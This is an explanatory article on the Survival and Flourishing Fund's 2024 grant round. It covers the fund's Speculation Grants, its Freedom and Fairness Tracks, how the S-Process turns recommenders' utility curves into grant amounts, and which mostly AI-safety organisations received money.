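# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round: structure, funders, recommenders and totals

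## What is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and what did it change in 2024?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises applications and evaluations to help large donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide which organisations to support. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and many of the organisations it recommends work on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2024 SFF ran one general grant round for Tallinn, with twelve outside evaluators, and expected it to bring applicants $19.86 million. It also changed the entry conditions and split the evaluators into three panels.

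The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself on its home page as a "virtual fund": it runs the application and evaluation process, and donors decide where their money goes. According to its FAQ, SFF is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants itself. The money goes through other channels, including a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (an account at a public charity, which makes grants from it on the donor's advice) and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation whose primary client is Tallinn. SFC pays grants to companies and develops the evaluation software. Because SFF does not distribute the money, it publishes "recommendations" rather than "grants", even when the donor has already settled on the amounts.

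SFF began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that had received the money from Tallinn. BERI co-founder Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its evaluation method. Three days before an early deadline, a forum notice, *survival and flourishing fund applications closing in 3 days*, reported that few applications had come in for a planned $1 million to $2 million in grants.

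### Funders, recommenders and Speculation Grants

Funders are the donors whose money a round distributes, and they make the final decision on each grant. SFF and the funders invite recommenders to read the applications and state in numbers how valuable money would be to each applicant. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", is SFF's method for turning those numbers into grant amounts. The recommenders change from round to round, and SFF publishes their names only if they agree, as six of the twelve did in 2024.

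Because a round takes months, SFF also offers Speculation Grants as a faster option. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (February 2025), about 40 Speculation Grantors each have a budget, typically $400,000, from which they can approve grants without waiting for a round. The applicant then goes through the next round. If an organisation has received Y dollars as a Speculation Grant and the round's recommendation is Z dollars, it gets a further max(0, Z − Y). For example, an organisation that received a $50,000 Speculation Grant gets another $150,000 if the recommendation is $200,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

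The recommenders' verdict determines how far SFF refills the Speculation Grantors' budgets. In SFF's own example, a grantor, Alice, has $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to one organisation. By the recommenders' figures, this grant was worth the same as 33,000 of the most valuable dollars in the round. Tallinn decides to spend three times the total value measured in this way on refilling budgets, so Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. A grantor who wants a larger budget therefore has an incentive to back applicants that the next recommenders will rate highly.

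### From two rounds a year to one

Between 2020 and 2023, SFF held two rounds a year, labelled H1 and H2 for the halves of the year. The figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | SFF's advance estimate ($ million) | Total distributed or expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.76 |
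| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |

The two rounds of 2021 were almost the same size, and each had its own call for applications and list of results. In 2023-H2, the last half-yearly round, a single panel of six recommenders advised two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The total of $21.29 million included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders, because Tallinn asked SFF to announce the two together. SFF's own panel recommended $9.16 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The comparable figure for 2024 is $19.01 million, so the single 2024 round was about twice the size of the half-yearly round before it, although the headline total fell slightly.

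SFF initially left open how many rounds it would hold in 2024. When it introduced its Initiative Committee, a small group that makes grants without applications, it wrote that the committee would work that year alongside "at least one" S-Process round. SFF went on to hold one general round and a smaller one restricted to FlexHEGs, chip-level mechanisms for verifying that developers comply with agreements on AI. It gives no reason for ending its half-yearly rounds in its application announcement, its list of announcements or its FAQ. By March 2026 the FAQ referred to the "annual" round.

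### The timetable

Applications for the round closed at the end of 1 July 2024, Pacific time. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) calls this the "extended deadline" but doesn't give the original date. Speculation Grantors had until 17 July to approve grants that would count for the round. SFF expected to announce the results in September or October and to pay the money between three weeks and three months later. Payments could therefore have run past the end of October, by which time SFF planned to distribute the funds according to the opening of the same announcement, though it also called the dates "highly tentative". The results page has no publication date and dates the round only to the second half of 2024.

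Holding one round a year made the deadline matter more. SFF moved late applications to the next round rather than rejecting them, and the University of Southern California's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* (2025) gives that round's deadline as 2 May 2025. If an organisation missed the 2024 deadline by a day, the next one was ten months away, though it could still receive a Speculation Grant in the meantime.

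### A new condition for entry

Until 2024, an organisation could enter a round without requesting a Speculation Grant. In 2024, SFF made the request compulsory and warned that it would discard any application without one. Applicants therefore had to complete three forms: a long-form application, a "rolling" application that linked to it (with separate versions for charities and companies), and a Speculation Grant request that used the ID number from the rolling application.

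SFF was not entirely consistent about whether applicants had to receive a Speculation Grant, rather than just request one, to be considered in the round. It told applicants that receiving one was a prerequisite. It told recommenders that they had to at least skim every application that had received one and were free to evaluate the others. In practice, the round worked as SFF had told recommenders. A Speculation Grant guaranteed consideration, and an applicant without one depended on a recommender taking an interest.

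The threshold was $10,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, an account by one of the recommenders. He thought the filter "greatly raised the average quality" of the applications that reached the panels. Even so, each recommender faced well over 100 applications, several times the number he had seen as a recommender in 2021. He is also a Speculation Grantor, so he could see the applications that the filter stopped, but the role also gave him some reason to think well of the filter.

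The exception appears more important in the published results than the rule suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 grantees and shows no Speculation Grant for nine of them. The Fairness Track, one of the two new panels, backed eight of those nine, and those eight account for about $1.87 million of the $2.26 million it recommended. If SFF had applied the strict version of its rule, most of the Fairness Track's money would have had to go elsewhere.

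It is less clear why the Speculation Grantors did not back these applicants. SFF had told them to keep the new panels' aims in mind, since proposals that earlier recommenders would have passed over might now win support. But the grantors knew earlier recommenders' preferences better than those of a panel that had never met, and their budgets depended on predicting recommenders' choices correctly. Some of the eight may also have applied at a recommender's invitation, which SFF allows, and may have had little contact with the grantors.

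### The Freedom and Fairness Tracks

SFF calls each panel with its own budget a track. The Main Track was the old single panel under a new name, with six recommenders and a planned $3 million to $10 million. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track each had three recommenders and a planned $1 million to $3 million. (The upper limits add up to $16 million, slightly more than the $15 million figure SFF gave for the whole round.) Applicants could flag their application for either new track to draw its recommenders' attention, but all three panels could consider every eligible application.

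In SFF's definition, a society is free when people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The Freedom Track sought applications with three aims:

- protecting freedom of speech, with allowance for the fact that attention is scarce and free speech may go unheard
- preserving other individual liberties, such as privacy, private property and freedom of association
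- maintaining the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that they can try different ways of regulating technology without harming one another

Under the other definition, a society is fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". The Fairness Track was for work that would give the global majority more influence over the uses, risks and benefits of AI, broaden representation in AI governance, widen access to AI and its benefits, resist monopolistic practices in advanced AI, and prevent conflicts and abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination. Both tracks address the worry that AI could concentrate power, but the Freedom Track is mainly concerned with what the powerful could then forbid, and the Fairness Track with who would be left out.

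SFF favors separate panels because it believes some values are championed mainly on the left or the right. In its view, these values are hard to represent in a bipartisan consensus, so they get less weight than they deserve, even when everyone would benefit from them. A separate track encourages strong proponents of a value to apply and sends their applications to reviewers who share it. SFF says it is not funding left-wing or right-wing politics in general, and that freedom and fairness only happen to look partisan at present.

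SFF notes in its results that the S-Process generally favours applications that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that everyone finds acceptable. One advocate of fairness on the old six-person panel could therefore have directed money to fairness projects without persuading the other five, as long as the funder gave that person's judgment some weight. If earlier rounds neglected such projects, the choice of recommenders and the pool of applicants are likelier causes than a need for consensus. Separate tracks address both by reserving seats and advertising for applications, so they are a reasonable remedy, though for a somewhat different problem from the one SFF describes.

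The results of the Fairness Track support the view that something had been missing. None of its eight grantees without a Speculation Grant received anything from the Main or Freedom Tracks. This doesn't prove that the other recommenders undervalued fairness, since they weren't required to look at applications without a Speculation Grant and may never have opened these. But a single panel of the old kind probably wouldn't have funded the eight.

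The evidence is weaker for the Freedom Track. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its three members, found few applications with strong arguments based on freedom. He asked how much weight to give the theme and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of other considerations. He ranked the explicitly freedom-focused applications higher and otherwise supported what seemed best to him. He also found the theme hard to apply. A light regulation today might prevent a heavy one later, so it was often unclear which projects favored freedom. Another drawback was that the three members had as many applications to review as everyone else but could compare notes only with one another.

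### What became of the new rules

SFF kept the structure in the next two years and raised the planned budgets.

| Track | Recommenders | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 3–10 | 6–12 | 10–20 |
| Freedom | 3 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Fairness | 3 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 2–4 |

SFF conceded in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that recommenders had substantially crossed the boundaries between tracks, which made the division by track less meaningful. The Freedom Track's three recommenders recommended $13.99 million, more than three times the top of their range, while applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million from all recommenders combined. By then the Freedom Track was working largely as a second general panel. The Fairness Track's recommenders recommended $1.8 million, which was below their range. SFF nevertheless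 repeated its 2024 argument for the tracks almost word for word in *S-Process Tracks*, last updated in March 2026.

The entry condition still applies, but in a milder form. Since early 2025 the application form has also served as the Speculation Grant request, so applicants can no longer miss a round by forgetting to request one. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept the guarantee for applicants who receive a Speculation Grant, and grantors can still approve one for two weeks after the deadline. It also specified an exception that lets a recommender "whitelist" an on-time application without a Speculation Grant. SFF describes this as rare and says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. The share was lower among organisations that won money in 2024, at 71 of 80.

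SFF still runs its general round every year. In 2025 it added Matching Pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations to a grantee up to a limit. In 2026 it added three smaller rounds with their own recommenders, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a recommender in the 2026 round, objects that applicants get only one chance a year and wait five months from the deadline to a decision. It also objects that they must explain why they need money quickly even if they do not. SFC's staff replied that this question is optional, and that Speculation Grants exist to provide faster funding and grantors had approved more than $8 million of them in April and May 2026. That is a fair answer for organisations that a Speculation Grantor likes, but the others still have to wait for the round, and a recommender may not consider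 them even then.

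## How were the recommenders' judgments turned into grant amounts?

Each recommender in the 2024 round drew curves showing how much good further money would do for each applicant. Tallinn drew similar curves for the recommenders, which determined how much money each of them would direct. Software then had the recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 to whichever applicant they valued most at that point. An applicant did well if it had one strong supporter. The round also had a simulated thirteenth recommender, built from the average of the other twelve, which directed some money to applicants with wider but milder support.

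### The recommenders

Six recommenders agreed to be named. Three were on the Main Track: Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus. Nell Watson, an AI ethics researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, were on the Freedom Track. Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was on the Fairness Track. Of the six who stayed anonymous, three were on the Main Track, two on the Fairness Track and one on the Freedom Track.

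The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told recommenders only that it draws up a list of candidates with its funders and invites people from it. In 2021, Tallinn looked for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, then chose the final group partly at random. In its FAQ, SFF encourages unsuccessful applicants to reapply because each round brings in new recommenders who will probably see the application differently. That is less true of the Freedom Track, where at least two of the three recommenders, Watson and Mowshowitz, returned in 2025, according to SFF's announcement for that year.

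Recommenders had to skim each application but could choose how much more closely to read it. Mowshowitz describes three or four meetings of three hours each, with most of the reading done before and between them. For most applications, he read the application once, looked at some of the linked documents, and concluded that the organisation was very unlikely to meet his bar. For the more promising ones, he emailed people who knew the work or spoke to the applicant, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. He estimated that around $1 million depended on his decisions alone, which is consistent with the $3.29 million that the Freedom Track's three members together recommended.

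### From curves to dollars

The S-Process starts from marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how much good the next dollar to an applicant would do, given what the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, because an organisation spends its first $50,000 on what it needs most and the next $50,000 on something less urgent. The units are arbitrary because the software compares a recommender's figures only with each other. If a recommender doubles all their figures, their turns still go to the same applicants.

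The members of each track then discussed their evaluations and revised their curves. In the previous round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), recommenders ran the simulation on provisional figures, saw which grants would result, and chose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They then updated the simulation with their new opinions. In 2024, as in the previous round, the figures became final at the end of the last meeting.

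Tallinn also specified a utility function for each recommender, based on how much he valued letting that person direct the next dollar. These functions determined the recommenders' budgets. In 2021 the recommender with the largest budget directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest. Because a funder can revise these functions, recommenders need utility functions of their own that give sensible results with either a small or a large budget. The method is called the "Simulation Process" because participants can see what would happen if the funder delegated the money in many different ways.

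The software then cycles through the recommenders. On each turn, it assigns $1,000 from one recommender's budget to the applicant that recommender thinks would do the most good with the next dollar, given what each applicant has already received from everyone. This continues until the budgets run out.

Tallinn could still adjust the resulting amounts. According to SFF, funders can also make grants that did not come out of the process, and can talk to recommenders outside it as much as they like. SFF publishes the amounts only after any adjustments, so its table does not separate Tallinn's changes from the simulation's output.

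Since the curves extend beyond the actual budget, SFF could also estimate how more money would have been distributed. For its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF reran the simulation once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $10 million, divided among the recommenders according to Tallinn's functions. The Center for AI Safety, for example, would have received another $320,000 or $640,000, respectively. SFF listed only amounts that came to at least $100,000 or a tenth of the organisation's base request. Todd warns that the list "isn't super reliable", because less thought went into what to do with this additional money.

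### A simplified example

This invented example leaves out discussion, Speculation Grants and the funder's adjustments. Suppose two recommenders, A and B, have $60,000 each, and there are three applicants, X, Y and Z. A goes first.

- A values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6. Both values fall in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. A sees no value in Z.
- B values the first dollar to Y at 8, falling to 0 at $80,000, and the first dollar to Z at 4, falling to 0 at $100,000. B sees no value in X.

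If x, y and z are the amounts already given, in thousands of dollars, A's curves are 10 − 0.1x and 6 − 0.06y, and B's are 8 − 0.1y and 4 − 0.04z.

For their first 40 turns each, A gives to X and B gives to Y, which brings both applicants to $40,000. A's next dollar is then worth 6 at X but only 3.6 at Y, so A continues with X until the money runs out. B's next dollar is worth 4 at either Y or Z, so B splits the remaining $20,000, giving $6,000 to Y and $14,000 to Z.

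The table compares this result with two other ways of spending the same $120,000.

| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take turns | $60,000 | $46,000 | $14,000 |
| A spends everything before B starts | $47,500 | $49,300 | $23,200 |
| One recommender with the average of both sets of curves | $58,500 | $61,500 | $0 |

If A spent everything first, A would give $12,500 to Y without knowing that B was about to support it, and B would have more left for Z. Taking turns largely avoids this, because A can see Y's funding increase and keeps the money for X.

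The averaged recommender's curves are 5 − 0.05x for X, 7 − 0.08y for Y and 2 − 0.02z for Z. When the money runs out, the next dollar would be worth about 2.08 at either X or Y. A first dollar to Z would be worth only 2, so Z gets nothing. Y, the only applicant that both recommenders like, gets $15,500 more than when they take turns.

This is why SFF says the process favours applications that at least one recommender is excited to fund. When A and B take turns, Y gets $46,000, the same amount it would get if A thought it worthless. Z has one supporter and receives $14,000.

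"Excited" is a little strong, since Z was only B's second choice. An applicant needs to reach the top of a recommender's remaining list before that recommender's money runs out, and how hard this is depends on how much money there is. In 2021 Mowshowitz thought that any single recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good applicants, so an organisation could win a grant by seeming better than nothing. In 2024 he expected to run out of money before he had funded even the applicants he was keenest on, so an organisation he merely approved of had little chance of getting money from him.

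### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is the real counterpart of the averaged recommender in the example. SFF built it from an equally weighted average of the twelve recommenders' functions. It had a share of the money alongside theirs and accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in the round, or about 9%.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender made the greatest difference to applicants that several people rated fairly well but nobody put near the top. It recommended grants to three organizations that received nothing from the three tracks: The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance ($97,000), the think tank Pour Demain ($70,000), and Columbia University's History Lab ($27,000). But an average can also be high because a few people strongly favor an applicant. The AI Objectives Institute received $119,000 through the Synthetic Mean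 Recommender, although the Main and Freedom Tracks gave it nothing and the Fairness Track had already given it $419,000.

Averaging also makes the scale of the figures matter. If B multiplied every figure in the example by ten, taking turns would give the same result, but the averaged recommender would give Y about $64,400, Z about $55,600 and X nothing, because B's figures would far outweigh A's. To prevent this, SFF would have to put everyone's figures on a common scale before averaging. Its 2024 announcement mentions only equal weights, which could mean a plain average. The 2025 announcement says more clearly that the weights give each recommender "an equal amount of influence".

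The Synthetic Mean Recommender also gave recommenders a reason to carefully evaluate applicants they did not expect to fund. Mowshowitz assessed these applicants as best he could because his figures would affect the average. Most of those figures still came from a single reading of the application, so the average combined many quick impressions with fewer careful judgments.

### Anonymity and conflicts of interest

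Recommenders can change their minds about being named at any time during the round. They may also publish their own figures if they protect other recommenders' anonymity and applicants' privacy. SFF accepts that this could help someone work out an anonymous recommender's figures, and asks people not to try. The risk is greatest in a small track. If Watson and Mowshowitz both published their figures, a reader could compare them with the Freedom Track's total for each grantee and learn a good deal about the third member's choices.

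SFF's application and results announcements for 2024 do not include a conflict-of-interest rule. In the 2021 round, recommenders declared possible conflicts at the start and the panel voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from decisions about Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and believed that this cost it a decent amount of money. Recommenders were still declaring conflicts and voting on them after SFF introduced Speculation Grants.

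Mowshowitz founded the Balsa Policy Institute, and the whole $33,000 recommended for it in 2024 came from his track. If the 2021 rule still applied, the recommendation must have come from Watson, the anonymous third member or both. SFF publishes amounts by track rather than by recommender and does not list recusals, so its table is consistent with the rule but does not show whether the panel followed it.

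The sum is only 1% of the track's total, and $10,000 of it had already gone to Balsa as a Speculation Grant. Recusal is a weaker safeguard in a panel of three than in one of six, because it leaves only two people to judge a colleague's organisation.

### What the recommenders thought of the process

Mowshowitz criticised the S-Process in detail after the 2021 round, and his account of 2024 describes how far it had changed. One of his main complaints was that it rewarded applicants for asking for a lot of money. At the time, recommenders could set only the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between them curved. With a straight line, if an organisation could use $1 million, the next dollar after its first $100,000 was still worth 90% as much as the first. If an equally good organisation could use only $100,000, the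 next dollar at that point was worth nothing. A large request therefore made even the first $100,000 easier to get.

By 2024, recommenders could build the curve from several straight segments, so Mowshowitz could give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high priority and anything beyond that almost none. This is the clearest case of a change that addressed one of his criticisms. He also went through the applications to check whether the requests were reasonable, since many organisations were asking for far more than they had ever spent. He suspected that some had read his advice from 2021. He thought that asking for more probably still helped slightly, but it had backfired with at least one recommender.

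SFF has made less progress on grants that some recommenders consider harmful. When the software takes turns among recommenders, a project needs only one who wants to fund it, whether the others think it is mediocre or dangerous. Under the rules in SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), any recommender could veto an organisation's appearance on the published list, but a funder could still give it the money. The 2021 panel voted unanimously to give up this veto because its members wanted the list to be complete and worried that not using a veto would look like endorsing the grant. In 2024 recommenders could instead register a public disendorsement, which also did not block the grant.

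Mowshowitz had suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers, and first funding the organisations that most recommenders would support if each controlled the whole budget. The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly achieves the second, since it reserves money for applicants with broad support. SFF's description of the 2024 process does not mention negative numbers. Without them, a recommender can only enter zero for a project they think would do serious harm, the same figure as for one that would do nothing.

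The shortage of time had become worse because recommenders had more applications to review but no more hours to review them. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz proposed hiring people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began. The Speculation Grant filter helps, but the recommenders still have to do most of the research themselves.

When time is short, recommenders rely more on people they know. Mowshowitz was most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify a major accomplishment himself. He acknowledges that this favours insiders and says he tried to correct for it, though probably not enough: "I don't know what to do about that under this kind of structure". The Speculation Grant requirement may add to the problem, because an outsider now usually has to persuade a grantor before any recommender looks at the application.

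Todd was more concerned with the funding available outside the round. He estimates that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several categories of work. By his estimate, organisations in those categories had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. He says the round exceeded its planned maximum in response to the good opportunities this had created, but the extra money still didn't fill all the gaps.

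Mowshowitz took other funders into account too. He gave more weight to organisations that would struggle to raise money elsewhere, and less to large grants for well-known ones such as METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. He also marked down organisations that recruit and train people for the field, partly because he expected others to favour them.

If "others" included his fellow recommenders, that last adjustment was largely unnecessary, because the software already reduces the value of a recommender's next dollar to an applicant as other people fund that applicant. This is why A's next dollar to Y lost value while B was giving. The lower figures would also have fed into the Synthetic Mean Recommender and reduced its support for these organisations.

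## Which organisations were funded, and how did the tracks differ?

The round's recommendations totalled $19.01 million for 80 grantees, most of them working on risks from AI. Three organisations account for a fifth of the money. The Main Track supplied most of the large sums, and the Freedom Track spread a much smaller budget over almost as many organisations. The Fairness Track gave nearly all its money to groups that the other two tracks did not support.

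The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table with one row per grantee, showing how much each track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed and any Speculation Grant the grantee already had. SFF gives the total for each track, and the other figures below are calculated from the rows. SFF describes the list as "most of" the final recommendations and warns that some grants may fall through, but the rows add up to the full $19.01 million.

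### The largest grants and the kinds of work

The three largest recommendations were $1.621 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $1.146 million for the Center for AI Safety, and $1.083 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises on AI and biosecurity policy. These add up to $3.85 million, or 20% of the total. The first two are closely linked. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) treats them as a single entry under one leader, Dan Hendrycks, and describes their work as research, field-building and advocacy. Together they received 15% of the money.

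The next largest sum was much smaller, at $639,000. Just over half the money went to 14 grantees. The median recommendation was about $144,000, and the smallest was $5,000, for the legal non-profit Foxglove.

The grantees' work falls roughly into these groups, with some of the larger recommendations in each:

- technical research on AI safety: FAR AI ($383,000), Timaeus ($343,000) and Apollo Research ($251,000)
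- policy: the Foundation for American Innovation ($518,000), Global Shield ($424,000) and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ($364,000)
- training: MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers ($639,000), and the Talos Network ($123,000)
- journalism: the Tarbell Fellowship, for reporters covering AI ($520,000)
- biosecurity: SecureBio ($254,000), SecureDNA ($128,000) and Blueprint Biosecurity ($78,000)

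The boundaries between categories are loose because all 80 grants are for general support, so an organisation that does both research and lobbying can divide the money between them as it likes. AI still clearly dominates the round, and the three biosecurity specialists together received 2.4% of the total. A few grantees work on other subjects. Balsa, for instance, commissions studies of the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels.

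Many small projects have no charitable status of their own and take donations through an established charity, so SFF's column of receiving charities does not always show which organisation the money was for. Rethink Priorities, for example, received a recommendation of $99,000 for itself, but it is also the receiving charity for Apollo Research, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which received recommendations totalling another $496,000.

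### How the tracks compare

| Source of recommendation | Planned ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) | Grantees | Average per grantee | Grantees with nothing from any other track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 46 | $256,000 | 23 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 43 | $76,000 | 22 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 14 | $161,000 | 9 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | 1.69 | 43 | $39,000 | 3 |

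The Main and Freedom Tracks exceeded their planned budgets, while the Fairness Track stayed within its range. The Main Track distributed the most money, partly because it had twice as many recommenders as either of the others. It also distributed more per recommender, about $1.96 million compared with $1.10 million in the Freedom Track and $0.75 million in the Fairness Track. Since Tallinn's curves set the recommenders' budgets, these differences reflect his confidence in the recommenders as well as the quality of the applications.

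The Main and Freedom Tracks shared 21 grantees but often gave them very different amounts. Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes, received $353,000 from the Freedom Track and $39,000 from the Main Track. The Center for AI Safety received $1.05 million from the Main Track and $19,000 from the Freedom Track. Eleven of the Freedom Track's 43 contributions were below $20,000 each and totalled $91,000.

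Some of the small grants may have been meant as endorsements. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to give small sums to well-known organisations for this purpose, and METR, his main example, received $2,000 from his track. But a small grant can also result from the turn-taking, if other recommenders had already funded the organisation.

The two tracks also differed on organisations that train people or pass money on to others. The Main Track gave $1.85 million to MATS Research, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Manifund and Impact Academy, and the other tracks gave them nothing. Mowshowitz considered organisations that regrant money "clearly wrong choices from within SFF". He also expected others to favour training programmes, as the Main Track did. His track still gave $64,000 to the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy.

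The Freedom Track was more willing to fund abstract research. It was the only source of money for the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory ($213,000), for Eisenstat Research Directions ($103,000) and for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute ($53,000). That fits Mowshowitz's view that mathematical work on the foundations of agency was worth funding even if results took a long time. This research has no obvious connection with freedom as SFF defined it, so at least part of the track's distinct character came from its members' tastes.

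The Fairness Track differed most from the other two. About 93% of its money went to nine grantees that received nothing from the other tracks, and about half went to universities. Its university grants included $365,000 for Professor Emma Pierson's work at the University of California, Berkeley, $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab and $233,000 for a programme at Cambridge. The Main Track made only one grant payable to a university, for $4,000, and the Freedom Track made none.

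FAR AI, the Tarbell Fellowship and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were the only organisations that received money from all three tracks. No other organisation received money from both the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. However, the Main Track supplied 96% of the funding for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, while the Fairness Track gave it $10,000 and the Freedom Track $8,000.

### Three routes to a grant

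The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, received $505,000, of which $352,000 came from the Freedom Track, $82,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and $71,000 from the Main Track. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and apparently risked most of his net worth to keep his right to criticise the company. Mowshowitz thought this alone made a strong case for rewarding him retrospectively, and ranked the application first among those he was eager to fund.

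The table does not divide a track's money among its members, so it doesn't show how much of the $352,000 was due to him. The Main Track's smaller sum does not prove that its members thought less of the project, because each $1,000 from the Freedom Track reduced the value of giving another $1,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list of recommendations shows larger sums for the project in later rounds, with $1.535 million in 2025 and $1.305 million in 2026, not counting Matching Pledges.

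The AI Objectives Institute received slightly more in 2024, $538,000, all of it from the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, each of which gave it more than they gave any other grantee. Three of the twelve recommenders averaged in the Synthetic Mean were Fairness Track members, and their enthusiasm may explain the size of its grant. Several of the other nine may also have thought well of the institute but run out of money before reaching it. The institute was not among the 2025 recommendations, when the Fairness Track's recommenders directed less money, but it returned in 2026 with $312,000.

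The Future Society's $97,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender alone, and only $47,000 of it was new money because the organisation already had a $50,000 Speculation Grant. Without the simulated recommender, it would have received nothing beyond that grant, unless the other recommenders had funded it from their larger budgets. A year later SFF recommended $336,000 for it. In 2026 it received $42,000 from Tallinn, again excluding Matching Pledges, and $277,000 from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had joined as a funder. An organisation that narrowly missed everyone's list one year could therefore do well with a different panel and a larger budget.

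### Speculation Grants as tickets of entry

SFF lists Speculation Grants worth a total of $4.83 million for 71 of the 80 grantees. Of these, 21 were for exactly $10,000, the threshold for guaranteed consideration, and another 19 were for $20,000. None was smaller than $10,000. Many of these 40 grants therefore seem intended to get an application in front of the recommenders, leaving them to decide on the real sum. The 40 grants totalled $590,000, and SFF went on to recommend $7.28 million for the organisations that received them. Longview Philanthropy and the Tarbell Fellowship each received a Speculation Grant of $10,000 and ended the round with more than $500,000.

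The way the Survival and Flourishing Fund refills grantors' budgets also favours small grants. The fund values a $10,000 Speculation Grant by what the recommenders think of the first $10,000 to that organisation, which is normally the most useful part. A $200,000 grant also includes later dollars that they value less, so a grantor with a limited budget can earn a better return per dollar by making many small grants than a few large ones. Some of the small grants may have met small, urgent needs, and the amounts alone don't show which ones were made to get an organisation into the main round.

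Three organisations received 42% of the Speculation Grant money. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $1.12 million, almost three times a typical grantor's whole budget. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University received $480,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure received $420,000.

The recommenders endorsed the first of these grants and recommended a further $501,000. They disagreed sharply with the second, recommending only $32,000 for the Australian lab. Since a grantee keeps its Speculation Grant even when the recommendation is lower, the lab ranks 75th of the 80 by recommendation but 14th by the money it was due to receive. Six other grantees also had recommendations below their Speculation Grants, though by smaller amounts.

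SFF's February 2025 list of Speculation Grantors includes four of the six named recommenders (Turan, Solaiman, Watson and Mowshowitz). When a recommender is also a grantor, SFF removes that person's figures before valuing their Speculation Grants, so they cannot raise their own budget by favouring their own choices. The list also includes the leaders of two grantees, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure and David Kristoffersson of Convergence Analysis. This overlap suggests that some grantees were much closer to the process than others, but it is not evidence that anyone funded their own organisation, because SFF does not publish who approved which grant.

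Nine grantees have no Speculation Grant in the table. They are the History Lab and the eight grantees that together received about 83% of the Fairness Track's money. The blanks seem correct, because the 71 listed grants match the total that SFF says it had already distributed.

But a grantor may have approved a grant that SFF had not yet paid. SFF's announcement for 2025 defines guaranteed eligibility as "an approval" of the Speculation Grant request, not receipt of the money. If the same was true in 2024, some of the eight may have had guaranteed eligibility, so the 83% is best read as an upper limit on the share of the Fairness Track's money that depended on recommenders looking beyond the guaranteed applications.

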